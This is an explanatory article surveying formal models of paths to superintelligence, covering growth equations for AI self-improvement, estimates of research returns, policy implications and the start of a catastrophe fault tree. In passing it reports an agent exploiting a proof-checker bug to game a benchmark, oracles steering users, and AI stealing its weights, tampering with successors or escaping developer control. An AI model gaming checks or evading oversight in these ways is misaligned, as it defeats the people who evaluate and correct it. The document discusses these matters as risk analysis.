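# Formal models of paths to superintelligence: what they assume about AI's power, and how the assumptions shape policy

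## What the models assume, and why researchers wrote them

Formal models of paths to superintelligence are equations, fault trees, games and simulations that describe how artificial intelligence (AI) could come to far exceed human ability. AI safety researchers and economists have written most of them since the 2010s, largely to work out what governments and companies should do. Their advice varies widely, even among those who expect superintelligence. One person may recommend a ban on building it and another a quick launch. A formal model can show that the two agree on almost every premise and disagree on one, such as how much risk another year of safety research would remove. Someone who thinks the extra year would remove almost no risk has little reason to wait.

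A formal model is a description precise enough that anyone can derive its conclusions from its stated premises. It needn't contain much mathematics: a diagram of which failures have to coincide before a disaster happens is formal enough. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave a good test of formality, which is that people can agree on what a theory predicts while they are still arguing about whether it is true. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and took one side in most of the early arguments.)

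Some other terms recur throughout the literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI significantly more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is called hard if it happens too fast for people to intervene and soft if they have time to. A decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough to let a company, a state or the AI itself dominate the world.

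The threshold for superintelligence is partly a matter of taste. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set it very high in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. To qualify, an AI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to 2010 technology, because with much better technology they might first build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. An AI that only matched human experts in every field would not qualify, though the researchers concede that it could fairly be called a form of superintelligence too.

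### Capability, speed and power

Most of the models assume that AI becomes very powerful. This assumption has three parts that are easy to confuse: capability (AI far exceeds humans), speed (it gets there quickly), and power (its capability gives it great effect on the world).

Genewein and colleagues require superintelligence to be general. They exclude AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman at only one thing.

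An AI could be generally superhuman and still have little power. The usual example is an "oracle", a system that answers questions but pursues no goals of its own and has no direct means of acting on the world. It might not stay harmless, however. Genewein and colleagues point out that answering is itself a way of acting, and an oracle that aims only to predict well has an incentive to steer its users towards questions with predictable answers. Its owners also save money whenever they remove a human from the process, so an oracle lacks power only as long as someone keeps paying for human involvement.

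AI could also have great effects without superhuman capability. The same researchers estimate that better chips and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Work that only the richest laboratories can now afford would become widely affordable, with large consequences for jobs and politics even if AI became no more capable.

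*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 blog debate in which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described a future with very rapid growth but no decisive strategic advantage for any project. He expected that software copies of human brains could cut the doubling time of the world economy to between a month and a year. But he thought the leading project would be not much more than a year ahead of its rivals, and he found it hard to see how any leader could take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

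Yudkowsky wrote that a two-year takeoff would be fast enough. Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. By this point they were arguing about secrecy rather than how steeply the AI's abilities would rise, so a model that contained only a growth curve could not have helped them.

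Some limits also remain at any level of intelligence. Experiments on organisms and economies run in real time unless someone can simulate them well enough, and building anything takes time, energy and material. Anyone who assumes superhuman capability therefore needs a further premise about how that capability produces effects. Policies can target power and speed separately, for example by using containment to limit power or a pause to reduce speed.

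### From Good's argument to growth curves

The models grew out of an argument published in 1965 by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but only if it were "docile enough" to explain how people could control it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, quotes this condition, which Yudkowsky's quotation leaves out.

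Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on how much each machine improves on the last. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, every machine still builds a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement never reaches twice the size of the first step. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. An explosion requires something like this to remain true through many rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky noted that in another respect Good assumed more than he had to, since a machine that is very good at computer science could start the process even if it were poor at other things, such as charming people.

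Burden describes nearly all twentieth-century thinking on the subject as speculation, and dates the shift towards decision theory and probability to the 2000s. The 2008 debate took place during that shift. It was about whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else, an event the debaters called "foom".

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company named UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the main gains to itself, and plans to burst out one day and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He had in mind Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed computer tools that would help a team build better tools, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this strong start, Engelbart had lost most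 of his funding by the early 1970s and his team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason why an AI would be an exception.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a tool improves by 50% but accounts for 5% of a team's performance, the team gets 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the improved part accounts for half the performance, the gain is 25%. Engelbart could make copying and pasting easier, but he could not rewrite the parts of the brain that come up with good sentences and arguments. An AI might rewrite the equivalent parts of itself.

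Hanson and Yudkowsky then disagreed about which features of the past to reason from, a choice Hanson described as one between abstractions. He trusted concepts that economists had tested over decades, and those made farming and industry the relevant precedents. Yudkowsky objected that such concepts take the human brain as given, never enlarged or sped up, when his whole subject was what would happen if that changed. Hanson replied that every model is unrealistic somewhere, and that an untested concept is unlikely to do better. Both objections seem fair, so each man had a reason to discount the other's evidence, and they had no agreed observation that could decide between them.

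Yudkowsky's report of 2013 was an attempt to get unstuck. He asked each side to write down its return-on-investment curves, that is, how much cognitive ability a given investment of cognitive work buys, and to say which curves past observations rule out. He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. The number that mattered was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Enrico Fermi's team ran the pile at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late. With the same k and no need to wait for the late ones, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky was careful to say that uranium proves nothing about minds, but a metaphorical k gave him a way to line up the positions:

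- With k below one there is a fizzle. If an investment of w units of work returns only log(w), reinvesting the return barely helps. Take w as one million: the return is about 13.8, and adding those 13.8 units to the investment raises the next return by roughly 0.00001. The supporting observation is that many computing problems demand exponentially more effort for each equal step of progress.
- With k slightly above one there is a combustion, in which AI speeds up the whole economy gradually. This was roughly Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky understood it. The world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest what they earn, and for decades it has grown at a roughly exponential rate without exploding.
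- With k far above one there is an explosion. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was human evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up in intelligence cost exponentially more, he reasoned, it should have.

Hanson had already questioned the evolutionary step in 2008. Natural selection may have become more efficient as it built up reusable parts, so it could have kept a steady pace even as progress became harder. That objection stands, but it is much narrower than the dispute about abstractions, and biologists might be able to help with it.

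The plan was for researchers to formalise each person's position separately, then put the positions into a common format, with a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes. Finally, they would build a single model broad enough to contain something like the truth, and update its probabilities on the historical record. Yudkowsky doubted that everyone would trust this final model even if somebody built it, but he thought the earlier work was worth doing regardless.

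### Reasons for modelling, and a worry

Yudkowsky expected most of the benefit of formal models to come from exposing hidden premises. An informal argument can depend on a step that nobody has examined, as Good's did, and writing the argument out as a set of curves makes that step visible. Once two people have written out their arguments in the same format, they can also see where they differ, which the 2008 debaters never quite managed.

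Researchers also wrote these models to help people decide what to do. Yudkowsky thought a question was worth modelling if a surprising answer would change someone's policy and there was some hope of getting an answer. The slope of the self-improvement curve near human level is a good candidate because it determines whether the world would have time to react once AGI had plainly arrived. He would also have loved to know when AGI would arrive, but that depends on too many unknowns for a model to narrow down. A fault tree helps more directly with decisions about what to do because it shows which safeguards would block the most routes to disaster.

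Genewein and colleagues are more interested in early signs. They want forecasters to simulate many possible futures and look for thresholds that distinguish them. They would track, among other things, how much AI already automates AI research, since a rise could show up well before any intelligence explosion.

A standing worry is that expressing guesses as numbers makes them look more reliable than they are. Yudkowsky himself gives the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the computing power of the human brain in some detail and used the steady improvement of computer chips to predict when machines would match it. Machines reached that level in 2008, several years early, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. His hardware forecast was fine, but he wrongly assumed that enough hardware would be sufficient, and more careful arithmetic could not have fixed that. Hanson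 raised a related problem during the debate, which was that leaving diminishing returns and other muting effects out of the mathematics can make growth appear to accelerate to infinity.

Modellers mostly reply by expecting less of their models. Yudkowsky hoped for a few yes-or-no answers, expected early attempts to produce "Dunno", and said he would trust a complicated model more if a simple verbal argument gave roughly the same result. Genewein and colleagues recommend running several different models side by side, with honest ranges of uncertainty, and revising them often. Recommending a ban or a launch without a model also involves guessing at the risks, but the guesses go unstated.

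This is a decent reply, but it depends on the modeller's willingness to be surprised. Yudkowsky admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model ruled out an intelligence explosion, he probably couldn't help expecting to find a mistake in it. Writing the premises down doesn't remove such a bias, but it makes the bias easier for others to catch.

### The map in 2026

The DeepMind report is the most useful current survey of possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, though it is not a formal model. It describes four pathways, which could all operate at once and speed one another up.

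| Pathway | Main frictions | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up computing power, models and data | Shortage of good training data; cost of chips, energy and data centres | How much extra capability extra scale buys |
| New kinds of algorithm | Good ideas get harder to find; some may prove themselves only at great scale | What the new methods would be, and what they would need |
| Large groups of AGIs working together | Computing power for all the copies; the overhead of coordinating them | Which tasks groups do better than individuals |
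| Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI | Experiments and chip-making take time; progress becomes hard to measure | Whether the loop explodes, tapers off or does something in between |

Only scaling has a past record that forecasters can fit a curve to. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They don't claim that the trends will last that long, and each factor is uncertain.

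For every friction, the DeepMind team names something that counteracts it. One possible friction is that research gets harder. Economists have estimated that keeping chips improving at the traditional pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The team answers that if AI systems can do the research, tenfold yearly growth would allow 18 times as many of them for the same money after little more than a year. They acknowledge that this is slightly generous, because part of the tenfold growth comes from extra spending. With flat spending and their fourfold figure, it would take about two years, which is still quick. The more serious limit is that the argument covers only the thinking, and AI systems would still have to wait for their experiments, as human researchers do.

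Co-author Alexander Lerchner hypothesizes another friction, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. If he is right, and if superintelligence needs new concepts, self-improvement could slow to the pace of laboratory science. Groups of AGIs might still get around the barrier through their numbers and speed.

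The evaluation problem looks harder to dismiss. A system can improve itself only if something scores its attempts correctly, and nobody knows how to score general ability far above the human level. The report describes a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats. A self-improvement loop that relied on such a checker would get better at exploiting the bug rather than at proving conjectures.

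Deliberate slowdown is also on the list of frictions, and it is the only one people would choose. Yudkowsky had advised leaving it out of early models. He feared that one person would say an intelligence explosion doesn't matter because regulators will prevent it, another would say failed regulation doesn't matter because explosions are impossible, and nobody would examine either claim. He wanted modelers to ask first how fast AI could improve if nothing new stood in its way. Genewein and colleagues include slowdown but warn that economic and military competition might override it. Readers need to know whether a forecast assumes a slowdown, because a forecast that does cannot show that a slowdown is unnecessary.

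The DeepMind researchers commit to only part of the powerful-AI assumption. They think AI is unlikely to plateau near human level, at least if groups of AIs are counted. They leave open how fast AI will advance and whether any particular bottleneck would merely slow progress or stop it. They insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they set aside most of the social consequences. They are most uncertain about recursive self-improvement, and they call for mathematical laws that would let forecasters predict its later course from its early stages. One attempt at such a law is the equation for returns to research, which in the simplest growth models determines whether self-improvement speeds up or stalls.

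## Growth equations: when self-improvement speeds up and when it stalls

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) contains an early growth equation for AI. Solomonoff reasoned that computing gets cheaper because of the work of computer scientists. Its price was halving about every four years, and he assumed that twice as many computer scientists would halve it every two. Once machines can do computer science, each year's budget buys more machine researchers, who bring prices down faster, so the next year's budget buys even more. On these assumptions, growth reaches infinity on a definite date. His calculation starts when $100 million would buy machines equal to the whole computer science community, which he expected around 2025. If another $10 million were spent on machines each year, growth would reach infinity about 11 years later. Solomonoff did not take this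 result literally, because an infinity in science usually means that the equations have stopped applying. He instead expected at least hundredfold growth over those 11 years. The model's main weakness is its assumption that improvements never get harder to find, so the same number of researchers always cuts the price at the same percentage rate.

The formula in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* allows for improvements becoming harder to make. It sets the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equal to optimisation power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that none of these quantities has a unit. He shows that if effort rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, but only linearly when recalcitrance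 also rises in proportion to intelligence. The formula helps sort out intuitions, but nobody can use it to forecast without a way to measure recalcitrance.

### What r means

The modern model, which comes from the economics of research, replaces intelligence with something closer to countable. Call the level of AI software A. It doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when an improvement of some other kind is equally useful. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

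growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, as in "5% a month". S is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A slows progress by 29% if effort stays the same.

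The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. If human researchers keep software growing at a steady rate, the left-hand side of the equation is constant, so the rise in S^λ must cancel the fall in A^(−β). This happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as S, which means that software doubles r times when cumulative research effort doubles. People can therefore estimate r before AI does any research, by dividing the historical growth rate of software by that of research effort.

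Now let AI take over the research. Every doubling of A supplies twice as many researchers, so S rises in step with A and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth accelerates, while if λ is smaller, r is below 1 and growth slows. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a constant rate.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of software raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 0.93 times as long. If the first takes a month, the second takes 0.93 months and the third 0.87. These times form a geometric series that adds up to 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that period.

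If the two numbers are swapped, r = 0.83 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last. Growth continues but keeps slowing, and the doubling times have no finite sum.

The two curves differ less early on than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about seven and a half months in the first case and 14 months in the second. The next ten take under four months and 28 months respectively. For anyone mainly worried about the first thousandfold improvement, the length of the first doubling matters at least as much as r.

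As in Solomonoff's model, growth would not actually become infinite. A given set of chips performs a limited number of operations per second, and no software could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. As software approaches its ceiling, r has to fall to zero, and progress levels off after its initial acceleration. In practice, the size of the software gains possible before that happens is what matters.

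### What the past suggests about r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They asked whether AI that had fully automated AI research could drive an intelligence explosion through software alone. They held the amount of hardware fixed because sceptics of an explosion often say that chip factories take too long to build.

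Eth and Davidson's best data come from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. The research group Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and made a central estimate of r = 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. That gives r = 4, though Eth and Davidson advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

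These figures leave out most new abilities and most improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. Allowing for both, Eth and Davidson guessed that r is currently between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5–2 because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which the AI researchers in their scenario would not have. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if nobody stepped in to slow it.

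Self-improvement could be fast even if it fizzles. Automated research would begin with a huge workforce, because the computing that trains a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson expected this number to rise to many millions within a few years. If that workforce cuts the time for the first doubling of software to a month and r is only 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think that is roughly as fast as the best AI improves now with the help of more and better chips. With r = 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19 days, then 12, then 7.6.

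### How quick and how big

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a Forethought follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, turns this argument into a forecast. They split research effort equally between labour, which grows with A, and computing power for experiments, which stays fixed. Only the labour half feeds back into growth, so r becomes 0.5 × λ/β. Their median values are λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which again gives r = 1.2. Growth accelerates more gently than in the earlier example, with each doubling taking about 3% less time than the last.

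They got to 1.2 by adjusting the image-recognition figure five times:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Doubled | Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Raised by 45% | Developers also improve models after initial training | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
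| Multiplied by 9/16 | Researchers can't pick the easy improvements that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Reduced by 0.5 | By 2030, software will be closer to its ceiling | 1.2 |

Each step is sensible, but changing a single judgement call would bring r below 1. Without the doubling in the second row, r ends up at 0.6. The cut by a quarter should arguably be a half, because labour and computing have equal weight and computing power is frozen after growing as fast as the workforce. That would make the final figure about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden may be right to use the smaller cut. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that researchers haven't been able to run more of those over time anyway.

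They also estimate r counting only cheaper operation and ignoring gains in capability. This gives an r between 1 and 2, close to the main estimate. But the calculation leaves out the last three rows of the table, and including them would lower r to between 0.3 and 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden treat r as uncertain and let it range from 0.4 to 3.6. One of their two other main inputs is how much faster software would improve at the moment of full automation, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally good AIs that think 30 times as fast. When they asked five researchers directly, the answers implied that software progress would be about ten times as fast. Asking about separate sources of improvement gave a factor of 28, and a simple economic formula gave 15. They chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, below all three estimates, partly because weaker AI would already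 have found some of the easy improvements. They assume that software currently doubles every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling after full automation would take 11 days.

The other number, the distance to the ceiling, is the most speculative. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, compared with perhaps 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. AI could then improve roughly ten-thousandfold before it learns as efficiently as people do. It could probably improve further, because people have little data to learn from, spend much of their time on things irrelevant to their work, and have to coordinate through slow speech. Adding up such factors, Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first automated researchers.

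Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress did. Three years of progress means a thousandfold rise in effective computing power, and it separated GPT-2 from the model behind the first ChatGPT. Thirty years of progress in one year seemed unachievable without a completely new kind of AI. Making AI retrain from scratch in every generation hardly changed the results. When AI took over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose to about 32%, largely because they started that version with a higher r and more room for improvement.

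Davidson and Houlden assume in their forecast that nobody pauses to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess legal risks. They are forecasting what the technology would allow, and a company that stopped for a month after every few doublings would progress far more slowly.

### Waiting for experiments

Modellers worry most about the objection that researchers need computing power to run experiments. If the number of researchers grows much faster than the supply of computing power, they will spend most of their time waiting for computers.

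Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. Davidson and Houlden set it at 1, which means that extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If it is below 1, fixed computing power limits research no matter how much labour is added. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs again have equal weight, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the effective research effort. With λ = 0.6, progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast, which is below the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

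In interviews for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of their computing power would slow their progress by about 40%. An elasticity of 0.5 would imply a loss of about 64%, so their answers suggest a weaker bottleneck. But they were imagining a shortage of computing power, whereas automated research would create an enormous surplus of researchers, a condition nobody has worked under.

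Eth and Davidson reply that software progress reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a better algorithm allows someone to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. The number of experiments would then grow along with A, and computing power would not really be fixed. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early. Small experiments can also be informative about large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

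This works well for experiments of a fixed size, but much less well if researchers need to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, because those models grow as software improves. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If that is typical, small experiments would mostly produce a long list of ideas that still need testing at large scale.

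A leading model can take months to train, and progress would hardly be explosive if every round of self-improvement included a three-month wait. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Retraining would then delay an explosion but not prevent it.

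Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a critique of AI 2027 by someone who trains language models, argues that much research depends on exploring data and trying things on a hunch. While training a model called Tülu 3, the author's team found that a small set of examples about following instructions also made it better at mathematics. They hadn't been looking for that and had no score that would have led them to it. The author also doubts that companies would give AI researchers free use of computers worth billions of dollars when human teams already compete for them. This suggests a test. If extra research led to runaway progress, companies should be moving computing power from serving customers to research. A move in the other direction would be evidence against runaway progress.

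### What the past figures may really measure

Every estimate of r depends on records of research effort and software improvement, and both sets of records are poor. Measuring effort by counting researchers or papers in one field leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, borrowed an important component from image recognition. Epoch AI argued in a 2026 review that most past estimates of software progress measured something other than what researchers thought.

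The review's best guess is that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At that rate, it would have fallen roughly a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later, but the two models don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

Better data probably account for a large part. Developers once trained models on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, pay for examples of the tasks they care about, and use larger models to write training material for smaller ones. An early example, DistilBERT, was trained from a larger model and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the larger model's training computation.

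Growth in computing power probably accounts for another part. Epoch AI cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared a modern transformer with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing. Extrapolating to recent scales gives an advantage of over 20,000 times, and most of the gain comes from two innovations. So a few good ideas became more valuable as companies bought more chips, and in the historical record, this looks like a steady flow of discoveries. The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, so the exact number deserves little trust, but the pattern is plausible.

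This can raise or lower estimates of r. Some earlier estimates assumed that efficiency improves only threefold a year. Replacing that with tenfold about doubles r, because r compares growth rates. But if bigger training runs caused much of the improvement, the estimates attribute gains from extra computing power to research, and r is too high. After the review, Epoch AI's reviewer thought an explosion less likely than before, though still possible, and gave about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, that is about five years of progress in one. Their results give it a probability between 20% and 60%, which is closer to the reviewer's estimate than the tone of the debate might suggest.

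More statistical analysis of the same records is unlikely to resolve this. The review suggests repeating experiments like Gundlach's with far more computing power, and studying how software progress changes when researchers are short of computing power. The second would be especially useful because it bears directly on the disagreement about bottlenecks.

Companies can also track how much of their own research AI already does. This shows how far automation has come and how much it is speeding up research now. If AI does a quarter of the work instantly, people still have to do the rest, so research goes at most a third faster. But this share isn't evidence about r, because it doesn't measure how quickly improvements get harder to find. Tests of how well AI chooses experiments are more relevant, since good choices get more out of a fixed computing budget, but a single improvement of this kind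 speeds research up only once. To learn about r, someone would have to follow a series of improvements and see whether each takes more or less effort than the one before.

### Better at what?

If r is well above 1, the equation describes AI that rapidly gets better at AI research. Saying that it also gets better at everything else is a further claim.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this step fails. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) AI gets good at what it can practise, but for most tasks a company has no data for it to practise on, so learning more efficiently from data doesn't help. Programming is an exception because the written record is the work itself. For running a company or negotiating a ceasefire, the record is mostly commentary, and Reed compares learning from it to learning chess from commentary without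 seeing the games.

Simulation has a similar problem, because an AI shut inside a data centre could not tell whether its simulated voters or customers behaved like real ones. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on one popular test. Reed expects AI to become superhuman in most fields only through slow and expensive use in the real world.

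Benthall had reached a similar conclusion through a more abstract argument. A system that wants to predict the world better can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions or get better data. Accuracy and speed of calculation have limits. The system can only improve its assumptions intelligently by learning from data, and getting data requires interacting with the outside world. This argument is correct but incomplete, because Benthall doesn't say how far the system is from the limits. A limit does little to restrain a system that is still a factor of a million away from it.

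The obvious objection to Reed is that automated researchers might invent an AI that learns any new job quickly once it leaves the lab. Reed replies that the researchers would have no varied set of real problems to test it on. That seems a fair point about negotiation or biology. It is less reassuring about computer hacking, where the work is nearly all code and a data centre can set up realistic practice targets, so even a narrow explosion could be dangerous.

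### How long it would have to last

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a very long time, and that this is an extraordinary assumption. Good ideas usually become harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and physical limits eventually constrain growth.

The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Growth still accelerates if the workforce improves fast enough, so the outcome depends on how much harder research gets, and the evidence on that is the disputed evidence on r. Thorstad has a stronger case against the claim that the acceleration would be "sustained", because a value of r measured over a few years of image-recognition research is weak evidence of what r will be after software has improved a million times.

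But the forecasters no longer need growth to be sustained for that long. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from their median of 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, or a bit less than two orders of magnitude. Progress then slows but stays much faster than today. This is a weaker intelligence explosion than the one I. J. Good imagined, but it could still produce several years of progress in one. Thorstad's argument is stronger against the idea that AI will improve without any foreseeable end than against the claim that it might improve a thousandfold before anyone has worked out how to respond.

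### What follows for policy

Most proposals for governing advanced AI work through hardware. Governments would track chips, or require safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Eth and Davidson point out that an explosion driven by software would undermine both. The company leading it would already own the chips it needed, so limits on new hardware would come too late, and better software would soon make it possible to train dangerous models with less computing than any fixed threshold.

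A government could still limit how much existing computing power goes into AI experiments. This would work best if computing power is a bottleneck, but in that case an explosion is already less likely. If AI researchers can easily work around a shortage of computing power, an explosion is more likely and the limit will have little effect.

Waiting for clear signs of acceleration is also risky. If software doubled every 11 days, it would improve more than two hundredfold between a regulator's quarterly reports. Eth and Davidson therefore want companies to put safeguards in place before they automate their research. They suggest that companies measure software progress continuously, share the results with trusted outsiders, and test each new model's ability to do AI research before releasing it, and ideally before training it. Companies would also commit not to let AI push software progress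 past some limit, such as five times its recent pace, without certain protections. These would include security strong enough to stop foreign governments and the AI itself from taking the model, checks against a misaligned AI tampering with its successors, and outside approval for the most important decisions.

Reed concludes instead that if AI needs the real world to improve, the growing attention to what companies do with AI internally may be misplaced, and hospitals, manufacturers and others with valuable data have more bargaining power than they realise.

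The case for early safeguards can hold even if r is below 1. At r = 0.7, software could still improve thirtyfold in a year, starting from AI that can already do all the work of an AI company's researchers. The case is much weaker if automation brings only a small initial speed-up, as it would if experiments were a tight bottleneck. Companies would then have time to add safeguards as they went along.

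## A fault tree of superintelligence catastrophe

Rapid self-improvement would lead to disaster only if the AI also escaped its developers' controls and pursued goals that conflict with human welfare. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute diagrammed such conditions in a fault tree called ASI-PATH. They took the method from safety engineering, where analysts use it to work out how a nuclear power station could fail.

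### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a disaster back to its possible causes. The analyst writes the disaster at the top, puts the events that could cause it underneath, and does the same for each of those events until they are simple enough to study separately. Logic gates connect each level to the one above. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to happen for the event above to occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

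For example, nobody notices a house fire in time if a fire starts AND the smoke alarm fails. The alarm fails if its power is out OR its sensor is faulty. Suppose a fire starts in 2% of years, the power is out 10% of the time and the sensor is faulty 5% of the time. The alarm then works 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time and fails the other 14.5%. Multiplying by 2% gives a yearly risk of about 0.3%. This is correct only if the events are independent, and they may not be. An electrical fault could start the fire and cut the alarm's power at the same time. If every fire began that way, the risk would be 2%, about seven times as high.

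*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that, even if the events below a gate aren't independent, the event above an AND gate can't be more likely than the least likely event below it, and the event above an OR gate is at least as likely as the most likely event below it.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large application of the method was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The nuclear industry began to estimate accident risks this way after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the leading guide to the method, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, followed in 1981. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes an early calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged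 the agency from making such estimates until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

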